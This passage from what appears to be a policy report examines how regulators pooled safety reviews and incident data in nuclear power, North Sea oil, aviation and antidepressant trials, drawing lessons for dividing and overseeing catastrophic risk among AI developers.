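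Dividing a total risk limit among developers raises serious practical problems. A developer can't show that its risk is 0.2% rather than 0.4% when estimates vary by a factor of ten, so enforcement would reward whoever made the most optimistic assumptions. Equal shares would give a company with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a billion, while dividing the limit by market share would protect the largest companies. The official total would also leave out risk from developers outside the government's jurisdiction. If one developer used up its share and had to withdraw its model, attackers might switch to another developer's model, leaving the total risk almost unchanged.

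Shared causes also make developers more likely to fail together, which a limit on their combined risk can miss. With β at 0.1, the five developers with 0.2% shares would have about a 0.9% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, which is within the limit. But the chance that all five failed together would be 1 in 5,000, compared with about 1 in 30 trillion if they were independent. The government would therefore need a separate limit for simultaneous failure, and it is unclear which developer should give up part of its share when the fault lies with a common supplier. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget in a similar way among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. In that case, one organisation controls all the parts and can decide where to make cuts, whereas no one has that control over competing developers.

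One way around the measurement problem is to limit something easier to count. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need 8 permits for a run that used 10 units of computing power, while one with weak safeguards might need 15. He notes that emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by roughly 47%, after early problems with too many permits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a similar market, but mainly to encourage efficiency rather than to limit danger.

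Computing power is much easier to verify than the probability of a catastrophe, which makes Christoph's proposal more practical than dividing risk directly. But he acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up training runs to avoid the rules. Two training runs of equal size can also produce models with very different risks, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The multiplier is supposed to correct for this, so the system would depend on evaluators being able to compare developers' models and safeguards fairly.

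Another option is to make developers share the cost of a catastrophe. No single company could pay for the worst disasters, so each has less reason to prevent them than it should. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that sharing the financial exposure would give AI companies a reason to monitor one another. No one would have to divide a probability in advance, and companies might look harder for shared weaknesses. But to monitor well, companies would need access to each other's safety information, which competition law and trade secrecy limit.

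For now, a regulator could use an industry-wide total as a warning sign rather than a legal limit. It could apply the same rough method every year and investigate if the total rose sharply, even if it couldn't tell whether the true risk was 1% or 3%. It could also set limits on dependence that it could check, such as barring any supplier from providing the only important cyber test for more than two of the five developers.

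## What pooled review found in nuclear power

In November 1988, the NRC asked the owner of every American nuclear power plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owners sent back 75 submissions covering 108 reactor units, and the NRC and its contractors read them together. This is the closest precedent for a pooled review of safety cases. The reviewers found weaknesses that many plants shared, and owners made hundreds of improvements. But the reviewers often could not tell whether a plant with a low estimated risk was safer than the others or had more optimistic analysts.

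### The request and the guidance

The request, Generic Letter 88-20, called for an "individual plant examination". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on reporting the results, *Individual Plant Examination* (1989), each owner had to understand how severe accidents develop, identify the most likely ones at its plant, estimate their overall probability, and reduce it where necessary. The main number in each submission was the core damage frequency, an estimate of how many accidents per year of operation would overheat and damage the reactor's fuel. Owners could calculate it with a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a shorter industry method or some other systematic approach, and nearly all chose PRA.

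The guidance included a standard table of contents. Every owner had to list the events that could start an accident, show which systems depended on which others, and give its data on human mistakes and common-cause failures. It also had to name the studies of similar plants its team had read. Owners kept the full calculations themselves, in enough detail for an independent expert to reproduce any part of them.

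To compare the submissions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a database around a common list of reactor systems. A user could look up a plant's emergency feedwater system, for example, which supplies water when the normal supply fails, and see what other systems it needed, which accidents it could stop, and whether it failed in the plant's most important accident sequences. *Individual Plant Examination Database* (1997), the draft user's guide, warned that comparisons could mislead because analysts differed in how much they relied on backup ways of cooling the core. The database therefore also recorded which backups each analyst had counted on.

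Nobody had verified the entries, and the database left out corrections that owners made later. The NRC's reviewers mainly wanted to know whether an owner's process could find weaknesses. According to the NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), a second round of examinations that began in 1991 covered earthquakes, fires, floods and high winds, and for these the reviewers explicitly did not try to validate the owners' results.

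### Weaknesses that many plants shared

American plants use two types of reactor. In a boiling-water reactor, water turns to steam inside the reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a separate water supply in steam generators. Owners of boiling-water reactors reported core damage frequencies from about one in ten million to nearly one in ten thousand per year. Owners of pressurised-water reactors reported frequencies from a few in a million to a few in ten thousand per year.

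*Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* (Camp, Dingman and colleagues) attributes the lower average for boiling-water reactors mostly to their cooling systems. These reactors have more ways to pump in water, and operators can more easily lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps will work. But the ranges for boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors overlapped a great deal. Among pressurised-water reactors, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest averages was about as wide as the spread within either group. The NRC could therefore infer fairly little about the risk at a particular plant from who had designed its reactor.

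| Accident type | Boiling-water reactors | Pressurised-water reactors | Why plants differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station blackout (loss of grid power and emergency generators) | Important at most plants | Important at most plants | Number of generators, battery life, pump seals |
| Transient (a disturbance followed by other failures) | Important at most plants | Important at most plants | Dependence on support systems, backup cooling |
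| Loss of coolant (a leak or broken pipe) | Minor at all but one plant | Important at most plants | Number of cooling systems, steps done by hand |
| Internal flood | Minor at most plants | Important at some plants | Separation of equipment |
| Failure to shut down the reactor | Usually minor | Usually minor | Assumptions about operators, operating characteristics |

At most plants, no single accident dominated the total. Many plants shared a dependence on support systems such as electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. A plant might have several separate ways to cool its core that would all stop if one support system failed. The arrangement of these systems varied considerably between plants, which explained much of the variation in the results.

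The same few human actions also came up repeatedly. At boiling-water reactors, operators had to lower the pressure in time for the low-pressure pumps to work, or inject a boron solution if the control rods failed. At pressurised-water reactors, they had to switch the pumps to reuse water that had spilled from a broken pipe, or cool the core by "feed and bleed", pumping water in while letting it out through a valve. Analysts at different plants gave similar actions noticeably different chances of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft summary of the whole review, *Individual Plant Examination Program* (1996), known as NUREG-1560, discussed this variation separately for each type of reactor.

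Reading the submissions together also exposed some omissions. Several older boiling-water plants have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without pumps and appear more reliable than the equipment that replaced them in later designs. But Camp and colleagues noticed that some owners of these plants generally ignored possible pump seal leaks, which would effectively defeat the condensers. Part of the plants' apparent advantage may therefore have come from this omission.

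Pump seals also affected the risk estimates for pressurised-water reactors. Plants from two manufacturers had lower estimated risks partly because the industry believed their seals were less prone to damage. If that belief was wrong, many of the estimates were wrong for the same reason.

Most owners improved their plants as a result of the examinations. NUREG-1560 counted more than 500 proposed improvements, including changes to equipment, procedures and training. At Susquehanna, a plant in Pennsylvania, workers installed a portable diesel generator to recharge batteries during a blackout and connected the firewater system as another source of cooling water. Fewer than half of the owners said they had found a "vulnerability", but the NRC had let each of them define the word, so counting only declared vulnerabilities would have badly underestimated how much the examinations had uncovered.

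### Safer plants or more optimistic analysts

Camp and colleagues attribute the spread in results to differences in plant design, modelling assumptions and input data, but do not say how much each contributed. In most cases, one team had analysed one plant, so reviewers could not separate the team's effect from the plant's using the submissions alone.

Susquehanna's owner reported a far lower core damage frequency than the owners of similar plants. In its draft of NUREG-1560, the NRC attributed this to optimistic assumptions about equipment, operators and common-cause failures. Two engineers, writing in their own names, disputed this in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol. 1, Draft* (Kukielka and Jebsen, 1997). They argued that the plant had made real improvements and that its analysts had based their assumptions on detailed simulations and operating data.

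Kukielka and Jebsen's letter also shows how much a modelling choice can change a result. When Susquehanna's analysts switched accident simulation programs, the estimated chance that a damaged core would break through the reactor vessel fell from 30% to 1%. In a simulated blackout, both programs had core damage starting after 42 minutes. But vessel failure became unavoidable after 78 minutes in the first program and after 237 in the second, which left operators much longer to restore cooling. Kukielka and Jebsen had good reasons to prefer the second program, which the NRC had developed. But a reviewer comparing Susquehanna with a plant that still used the first would have seen a thirtyfold difference that came only from the software, not from the plants themselves.

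Kukielka and Jebsen also objected to making every assumption pessimistic. Susquehanna had once been at risk of a blackout if certain pairs of its four diesel generators failed. After a modification, all four had to fail. Under the usual assumptions about common-cause failure, the four were so likely to fail together that the modification did not seem worth its cost. The engineers said the plant's own records made such a strong link between the generators improbable. Their general point is sound, since exaggerating the risk from one cause can hide the benefit of fixing another. But their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because all four generators would rarely fail together even if the usual assumptions were correct.

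Some commenters on draft NUREG-1560 considered the final risk figure perhaps the least useful result of an examination, and valued the systematic search for weaknesses much more. Other commenters included PECO Energy, Carolina Power & Light and Texas Utilities, according to *Comments Regarding Draft NUREG-1560* (Hodges, 1997).

### No minimum standard

The clearest evidence that modelling choices affected the results came from plants that should have been nearly identical. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the campaigning group Union of Concerned Scientists, compared several pairs of plants in *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000). He complained that the NRC had required the calculations without setting a minimum standard for them.

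Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri had the same blueprints and materials. At both plants, a burst pipe could flood electrical equipment in Room 3101. Callaway's analysts ranked this as the most likely route to core damage, but Wolf Creek's analysts estimated that it was ten times less likely. For a small leak of reactor coolant, the two plants' estimates differed by a factor of twenty. In Tennessee, the Watts Bar plant at first appeared about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, which had the same designer and owner. After some recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two.

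Owners had not agreed on what counted as core damage. Some defined it by the water level in the reactor vessel and others by the temperature of the fuel.

Some of Lochbaum's comparisons are more convincing than others. He noted that Indian Point 3's estimated risk was 27% higher than neighbouring Indian Point 2's. That is a tiny difference for this kind of calculation, and the two plants had different owners, who may have trained their operators differently. But tenfold or twentyfold differences between plants built from the same blueprints are hard to explain by training.

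Lochbaum also objected that all the calculations shared unrealistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that plants contained no design errors, although the NRC had documented 3,540 such errors between 1985 and 1994. When the NRC's chairman asked about this in 1999, its head of research called it a "recognized weakness". A reviewer had to compare the submissions with the plants' records to find this problem, because none would have stood out from the others.

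The lack of a standard became a more serious problem as the NRC put the results to new uses. The examinations began as a search for weaknesses, but by 2000 the NRC was using risk calculations to decide which tests and inspections plant owners could cut back. The draft NUREG-1560 had a chapter on what a good PRA should contain. Kukielka and Jebsen agreed that quality mattered, but they thought it impractical to wait for perfect standards and expected standards to emerge from repeated use and peer review.

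Both sides got part of what they wanted. In 2002, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for PRAs, and in 2004 the NRC issued a trial-use guide on how owners could show that their calculations were good enough to support a decision. Peer reviewers check each part of a PRA against the standard and record where it falls short. The standard lists what an analysis must cover but mostly leaves the choice of method to the analysts, so two competent teams can still reach different answers, as benchmark exercises between risk analysts have shown.

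### The warning at Davis-Besse

Regulators can also pool records of what has gone wrong, and nuclear regulators learned the value of this from an accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, releasing cooling water from the reactor. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at low power, and nobody was hurt.

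In internal memos in November 1977 and February 1978, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers not to shut off the pumps too early. The company never sent the warning. On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators made the same mistake, but this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours and about half the core melted.

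An inquiry set up by the NRC concluded that somebody had to evaluate operating experience "on an industrywide basis". The NRC created an office to analyse operating data, separate from the staff who granted licences. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plant owners share experience and inspect one another. Both could circulate a warning without waiting for a manufacturer to do it.

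### Measuring how close each event came

The NRC also started a programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1979 to look for precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors now review 100 to 200 event reports a year and screen out about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst marks the failed equipment as "failed" in a risk model of the plant and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The plant's owner then has 30 days to comment.

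The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 0.1%. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 40%. It started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on one unit.

Analysts also check whether separate faults at one plant overlapped in time. For example, an owner might report that a pump was broken for three months, and another report might show that a second pump was broken for part of that time. Each fault might be minor alone, but the plant was much less safe while both pumps were out. The check can miss overlaps because analysts look back at most a year, and owners do not usually have to report the failure of one pump when another could do the same job.

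The records also show patterns across plants. In April 1974, operators at Point Beach in Wisconsin found that clogged filters were restricting flow to their emergency feedwater pumps. In November 1975, the same thing happened at Kewaunee, also in Wisconsin. Relief valves like the one at Three Mile Island also stuck open at Crystal River in 1980, Davis-Besse in 1985 and Turkey Point in 1986, but operators responded better than they had at Three Mile Island. At Crystal River, an operator with unreliable instruments correctly kept the emergency pumps running, and at the other two plants operators closed the backup valve. This is reasonable evidence that operators had learned the main lesson of Three Mile Island.

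The NRC's list contains 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one between 2000 and mid-2024. The number of operating reactors grew for much of that time, so the rate per reactor fell even more. Pooling probably helped, but it is unclear from the list how much, because owners also gained experience, the NRC introduced new rules, and the programme changed its methods.

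According to *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984), the first analyses used standard models for whole classes of reactor, and the industry complained from the start that these ignored features that made some events less serious. Other reviewers criticised the lack of any estimate of uncertainty. The NRC now builds its own model of each plant using common methods, which avoids some of the problems that arose when every owner chose its own methods.

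A separate database collects common-cause failures. For each event, engineers record the type of equipment, the cause of the failure and the coupling factor, which is what allowed one cause to affect several items. If a technician sets two generators wrongly, for example, the cause is the mistake and the coupling factor is the procedure followed for both. An owner who knows the coupling factor can see how to keep a fault from spreading, perhaps by having different people service each generator. Analysts also use counts of these events in the beta-factor model and similar methods. AI regulators could record incidents in the same way, since a shared test harness or supplier would be a coupling factor.

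### Turning a finding into a duty

Finding a shared weakness does not oblige anyone to fix it. In 1977, Congress required the NRC to draw up a plan to resolve safety problems that affected many reactors. Under the resulting generic issues programme, anyone can propose an issue. Staff screen it, estimate the risk, and decide whether to close it, study it further or require changes.

The NRC can act on its conclusions in several ways. It can simply tell owners about a problem in an information notice. In a bulletin or generic letter, it can ask owners to take action and legally require them to reply, often under oath. Owners don't have to take the requested action, but any that refuse must explain why, and the NRC can follow up with an order. It can also make a new rule to impose a permanent duty on every plant.

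Since 1985, most new requirements for existing plants have had to pass a cost test. The NRC must show that the change would make the public substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. Suppose a modification would prevent one core-damage accident per 100,000 years at a plant with 20 years left to run. Suppose also that such an accident would expose the public to a million person-rem, a unit that adds up everyone's dose of radiation. On average, the modification would avoid 200 person-rem:

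20 / 100,000 × 1,000,000 = 200

Until 1995, the NRC valued each person-rem at $1,000, so the benefit would be $200,000. A modification costing $500,000 would fail this simplified version of the test. But if analysts had underestimated the accident's frequency by a factor of ten, the true benefit would be $2 million and the modification should have passed. Differences as large as those between Wolf Creek and Callaway could therefore decide whether a plant had to fix a problem.

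The test has two main exceptions. The NRC doesn't have to weigh costs when a change is needed for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with an existing rule.

Some findings don't lead to new requirements. In 1999, the NRC closed its generic issue on common-cause failures with a type of notice that requires nothing from plant owners. Sharing the data took few resources and little time, but each owner decided what to do with it.

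Even when an urgent pooled warning is correct and reaches the right plant, negotiation can weaken the response. In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles on reactor lids at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of all pressurised-water reactors about their own nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse argued for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten a large hole in the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Analysts estimated that the plant's condition, which included other faults, had a six in a thousand chance of leading to core damage, making it the most recent event on the list of significant precursors.

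### Forty years of clogged drains

The history of one generic issue shows how slowly the process can work. If a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, water spills onto the floor of the building and collects in a sump, and pumps then send it back to the core. But the escaping steam can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris can clog the screens in front of the pumps. Because the pumps share the sump, one mass of debris could stop them all.

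- **January 1979:** The NRC lists the performance of sumps as an unresolved safety issue.
- **December 1985:** It reports that its old assumption, that half of the screen would stay clear, may be wrong. It closes the issue without requiring changes at existing plants, because its analysis doesn't justify the cost.
- **July 1992:** At Barsebäck in Sweden, steam from a valve strips insulation from pipes and clogs two of the plant's five strainers.
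- **May 1996:** After similar trouble at American plants, the NRC asks owners of boiling-water reactors to deal with the problem. They install larger strainers.
- **September 1996:** It opens a new issue, number 191, for pressurised-water reactors.
- **September 2004:** Generic Letter 2004-02 asks their owners to check their sumps and finish any modifications by the end of 2007.
- **July 2019:** The NRC closes issue 191.

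By 1985, the NRC had identified the weakness but lacked evidence that fixing it was worth the money. The Swedish event provided some of that evidence. In 2004, the NRC treated the modifications as necessary to comply with an existing rule on core cooling, so it didn't have to apply the cost test. Most owners then installed much larger screens fairly quickly. Much of the remaining delay came about because experiments unexpectedly showed that chemicals in the water could react to form a sludge that clogged even a thin layer of debris.

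Critics had complained about such delays for decades. In 1984, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that weak management was hampering the NRC's work on problems common to many plants. Lochbaum later accused the NRC of letting pressurised-water reactors run for years with sumps that it knew might fail. The NRC could reply that large pipe breaks are very rare and that in 2003 it had asked owners to take interim precautions, such as training operators to recognise a clogged screen. Those precautions made the wait less dangerous, but they came seven years after the issue opened. AI developers replace their models far more often than owners replace reactors, so a process this slow would usually finish after the models it concerned were retired.

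### The European stress tests

European regulators worked much faster after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling in March 2011. By the end of May, they had agreed on a common specification for "stress tests" of Europe's nuclear plants. Every operator had to assess how its plant would cope with earthquakes and floods, a loss of power and cooling, and a severe accident. Operators also had to assess how much worse conditions could become before the plant failed, so they could not just reply that they met their existing design limits.

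Operators reported to their national regulators by the end of October 2011, and the regulators submitted national reports by the end of the year. Teams of experts from other countries then questioned each regulator and visited some of the plants. Seventeen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine. The peer reviewers published their conclusions in April 2012, 13 months after the accident. They found that countries assessed natural hazards differently. They recommended measures such as regularly reassessing those hazards and better protecting containment buildings, which keep radioactive material from escaping after an accident.

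The common questions made the answers easier to compare than the American submissions had been, and foreign reviewers had less reason to defend a national regulator's past decisions. But the tests were quick partly because they relied heavily on operators' existing studies and engineering judgement. They also covered a narrow set of hazards suggested by the accident that had just happened, and left terrorism to a separate group. National regulators remained responsible for enforcing the recommendations, and some improvements took many years. In 2014, the EU made these reviews permanent by requiring its members to examine a shared safety topic together at least every six years. The first topic was the ageing of equipment, which Lochbaum had criticised American risk calculations for ignoring.

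## What pooled review found in offshore oil, aviation and medicines

A pooled review in the British North Sea also examined ageing equipment. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, inspected nearly 100 oil and gas installations under Key Programme 3 (KP3). Operators had needed accepted safety cases for these installations since the 1990s, under rules that followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Inspectors still found more than half of the installations in poor condition. In the United States, regulators have pooled flight data from competing airlines and drug trials from competing manufacturers, and both times they found a danger that the companies had not identified from their own records.

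### Oil platforms with accepted safety cases

Oil companies cut staff and maintenance when prices were low in the 1990s, and in 2002 two workers died as a direct result of failing equipment. HSE therefore focused on safety-critical elements, the parts of an installation that prevent a major accident or limit its damage. These include the deluge system that sprays water on a fire and the doors and ventilation of the refuge where workers shelter.

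Teams of three inspectors scored each topic on standard templates, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. Red meant a major failing or a breach of the rules, amber meant an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green meant all was well. A central committee then read the inspection reports and gave each platform one overall colour per topic, which probably evened out some of the differences between strict and lenient teams.

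HSE arranged the colours in a grid, with a row for each installation and a column for each part of the maintenance system. Powell (2008), who was head of HSE's Offshore Division, explained in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that a row showed how one installation was doing and a column showed how the whole industry was doing on one part of the system.

According to Offshore Technology, 58% of installations were rated amber or red for the physical state of their plant. The main structures and pipework were in reasonable condition, but valves and other secondary equipment were getting worse. Operators did too little full-loop testing, which checks a whole safety system from the detector to the valve that has to close. Some used one performance standard for installations with different equipment, or set no measurable pass mark, such as a maximum closing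 time for a valve. Their onshore managers therefore could not tell whether the equipment was good enough.

Mobile drilling rigs did better overall than fixed or floating production platforms. Powell suggested several reasons, including that customers audited the rigs extensively before hiring them. But even on the rigs, HSE had significant concerns about the refuge doors, refuge ventilation and deluge systems. Investigators had identified all three as problems after Piper Alpha.

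Performance varied a lot between platforms with the same owner, as well as between companies. Platform age could not explain this, because the variation extended to aspects of management unrelated to age. Good practice on one platform was not reaching others. Company audits mostly checked whether staff had followed procedures, and few companies had a formal way to turn the results into improvements.

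Powell also noticed that financial analysts regularly gave managers figures comparing their costs with competitors', but nobody gave them comparable figures for risk. A manager could easily learn that his maintenance was more expensive than average, but not that his valves were in worse condition. Each company had its own maintenance records, some showing enormous backlogs, but had no way of knowing that its competitors had let their equipment decline too.

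### What the safety cases had not shown

KP3 pooled inspections, and the safety cases alone probably would not have revealed the same problems. In their safety cases, many companies claimed that their safety management was better than average because they continuously improved it. A regulator reading all the safety cases together might have become suspicious that so many made this claim. But it would have had to visit the platforms to discover that few of the companies had the management structures to support the claim, or that a particular valve was stuck.

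A safety case also describes an installation at one point in time, but rust and maintenance backlogs build up daily. Current British rules require operators to review each offshore safety case thoroughly at least every five years, according to HSE. An AI regulator would face a similar problem. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and Irregular would have sincerely described their test environments as cut off from the internet. The regulator would therefore have to check a sample of developers' claims against the real systems.

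The industry disputed the seriousness of the findings. Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the operators' trade body, told Offshore Technology that he did not accept that the installations were unsafe. If they were, he argued, HSE would have had a duty to shut them down. He had a point about the headline figure, since an amber rating could mean a single isolated failure. But a broken deluge system does no harm until there is a fire, so a platform can run normally for years while its protection gets worse.

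Allen also said that large gas leaks had fallen from about 20 a year to four or five. HSE classes leaks as minor, significant or major, and his figure matches the major ones, so it leaves out significant leaks. There were still 60 to 70 of these a year between 2005 and 2008, according to an MP's speech in Hansard's *Westminster Hall* (2009), and the leak that destroyed Piper Alpha, the industry's worst disaster, was in the same category.

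HSE named no companies when it published its findings in November 2007, but its chair threatened to "name and shame" them if necessary (Izundu, 2007, *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*). Four months later, a newspaper obtained some of the names through a freedom of information request. During the programme, HSE had served 18 enforcement notices on companies including Shell, BP and Total. The industry began to share figures on maintenance backlogs, leaks and the faults that independent verifiers found, which let managers compare their own platforms with everyone else's.

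Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported that companies had dealt with every red rating by July 2009. But they were slower to learn from one another. Energy Voice reported that HSE's follow-up review found some companies still did not share information effectively even between their own departments, and still could not measure whether some safety-critical equipment worked as intended. Around the 35th anniversary of Piper Alpha, Energy Voice obtained 28 recent inspection letters describing serious faults on 15 platforms, some with thousands of hours of overdue safety-critical work. A single pooled review had clearly not fixed the industry's problems permanently, though the letters don't show how common the faults were, because inspectors write them about platforms with problems.

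### Why competing airlines share their data

In August 2006, the pilots of a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. It was the first fatal accident of its kind in the United States in 20 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier events in which pilots had used or nearly used the wrong runway. *Preventive Fusion* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that Jay Pardee, an FAA official, said that probably no single airline's database would have revealed more than one of them.

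This case supports pooling but also shows its limits. Most of the records came from databases that government agencies already held, so the FAA could have found the pattern before the accident if it had looked. Pardee acknowledged that analysts found the events only once they knew what to look for.

In October 2007, the FAA launched a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute measurements from their aircraft's flight recorders and written reports from employees about mistakes and hazards. Both kinds of data could embarrass an airline or get a pilot into trouble, and nobody has to provide them. The FAA and the airlines therefore agreed on several protections:

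- Airlines remove the names of the company and crew before sharing anything.
- The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, holds the shared data as an intermediary between the airlines and the FAA.
- The FAA may use the data only to improve safety and not to punish anyone.
- A board that includes airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each study.
- Employees can report their own violations without fear of legal or disciplinary action.

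Airlines also benefit because they can compare their own safety record with the industry's. Membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, when the programme covered 95% of commercial airline operations, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). The last protection has a drawback, though. An earlier Inspector General audit of the employee reporting schemes found inconsistent use and potential abuse, and the Inspector General wanted the FAA to make clear that reporting was not an amnesty, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

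### Warnings over the mountains

Airliners carry a terrain warning system that sounds an alarm when they are too close to the ground or approaching it too fast. Pilots descending through the mountains towards Oakland, California, were getting these alarms in the same area, according to Aviation Week's *CAST Tackles New And Old Safety Problems*. The FAA feared that pilots who heard too many unexplained alarms would hesitate when an alarm was real. In December 2007, the ASIAS board approved a study of alarms at several airports near mountains, its first study of this kind.

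Flight recorders showed where the terrain alarms had sounded. Analysts combined this data with terrain maps, weather records and FAA radar tracks, and found that many alarms occurred close to the minimum vectoring altitude, the lowest height at which a controller may direct an aircraft in that area. The rules for setting this altitude required only 1,000 or 2,000 feet of clearance above obstacles. If a controller also asked for a sharp turn or a fast descent, the aircraft could approach a ridge quickly enough to trigger the alarm. Some aircraft also dropped below the minimum altitude.

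The alarms were partly caused by controllers' altitudes and instructions, which affected every airline on the route. An airline looking only at its own flights could reasonably have blamed its pilots or equipment. Analysts needed the FAA's radar data as well as the airlines' records to find this shared cause. An AI regulator may likewise need records from suppliers and outside testers, since developers' own documents might describe only a problem's effects and not its cause.

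A contributor to AeroSafety World (2008) welcomed the pooling of flight data but urged care in using flight recorders to study unwanted terrain alarms. Aircraft had different versions of the warning software, and analysts thought this affected the alarms, so a map of the alarms partly reflected which version each aircraft had.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry partnership, responded with a plan to re-examine minimum vectoring altitudes. ASIAS was to develop the tools for this using digital terrain data, according to CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018). Analysts also used what they had learned in Northern California to find other places in the country with frequent alarms.

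### Data that inspectors could not see

The protections that persuaded airlines to contribute also kept the results from most of the FAA's safety inspectors. In 2013, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential data. The Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74% of those who knew about ASIAS said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. Only about half of the people it contacted replied, and those who wanted more access may have been more likely to reply. But the benefit they expected is plausible, because an inspector who knew about a problem at one airline could look for it at another.

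FAA officials replied that they had never intended the data for checking up on airlines. But they had promised to share trends with inspectors by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. A follow-up audit in 2021 found that inspectors still could not see national trends that would help them.

The Inspector General's staff also found that airlines sorted reports into inconsistent categories, which MITRE had to convert into a common set. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its flight data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download it. Some types of aircraft that made more than 100,000 flights a year were missing from the flight data.

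Only five of the safety team's 76 safety measures had come from confidential ASIAS data. That share is probably an unfair measure of ASIAS's usefulness, because Pardee had already referred to 70 of the measures in spring 2008, when ASIAS had barely started. ASIAS may have contributed to most of the few that came later.

### Confidential ratings in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island, also relies on confidentiality, but it knows which plant it is judging. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO presents the ratings to the industry's chief executives in a closed meeting rather than publishing them, as Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An executive with a badly rated plant has to face competitors who know that another accident could shut them all down.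 The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

This puts far more pressure on a weak performer than ASIAS does, because airlines in ASIAS don't know which data belong to which competitor. But the public gets even less information about nuclear plants than about airlines. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO's safety reports from a campaigning group. The court reasoned that INPO had provided the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them, and that companies might stop volunteering information if the government made it public.

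AI developers could set up a similar body, but INPO's success depended on unusual circumstances. Its members rarely compete for the same customers, and a strong regulator was ready to act if they failed to police themselves. AI developers compete directly, so they would have much more to lose from such frank meetings.

### Antidepressant trials in young people

Drug regulators can combine results more rigorously than airlines or oil inspectors, because companies test medicines in randomised trials. Each trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, so the two groups should differ only in their treatment. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed that GlaxoSmithKline had recorded some suicidal behaviour in its trials of paroxetine, an antidepressant, under the vague heading "emotional lability". The FDA then asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their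 trials of children and teenagers for similar events.

The companies had used different labels, so the FDA had experts reclassify the events. *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment* (Posner and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure. Nine specialists in suicide classified 427 event descriptions, with three of them judging each one without knowing whether the patient had taken the drug or the placebo. They identified 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had missed and rejected 12 that the companies had counted. They applied the label "suicide attempt" about half as often as the companies had.

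*Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) reported the FDA's combined analysis of 24 trials with 4,582 patients. Companies had sponsored 23 of the trials and the government had funded one. No patient had died by suicide. The risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95 times as high on the drug as on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. About four in every 100 patients on an antidepressant had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with two in 100 on a placebo.

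No single company trial had shown a statistically significant difference. In a trial with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on the placebo, doubling the risk from 2% to 4% would produce, on average, only four events against two, which the company could easily dismiss as chance. Combining many such trials makes chance a much less likely explanation. The analysts also compared patients only with others in the same trial, so it didn't matter much if one company had recruited sicker patients than another.

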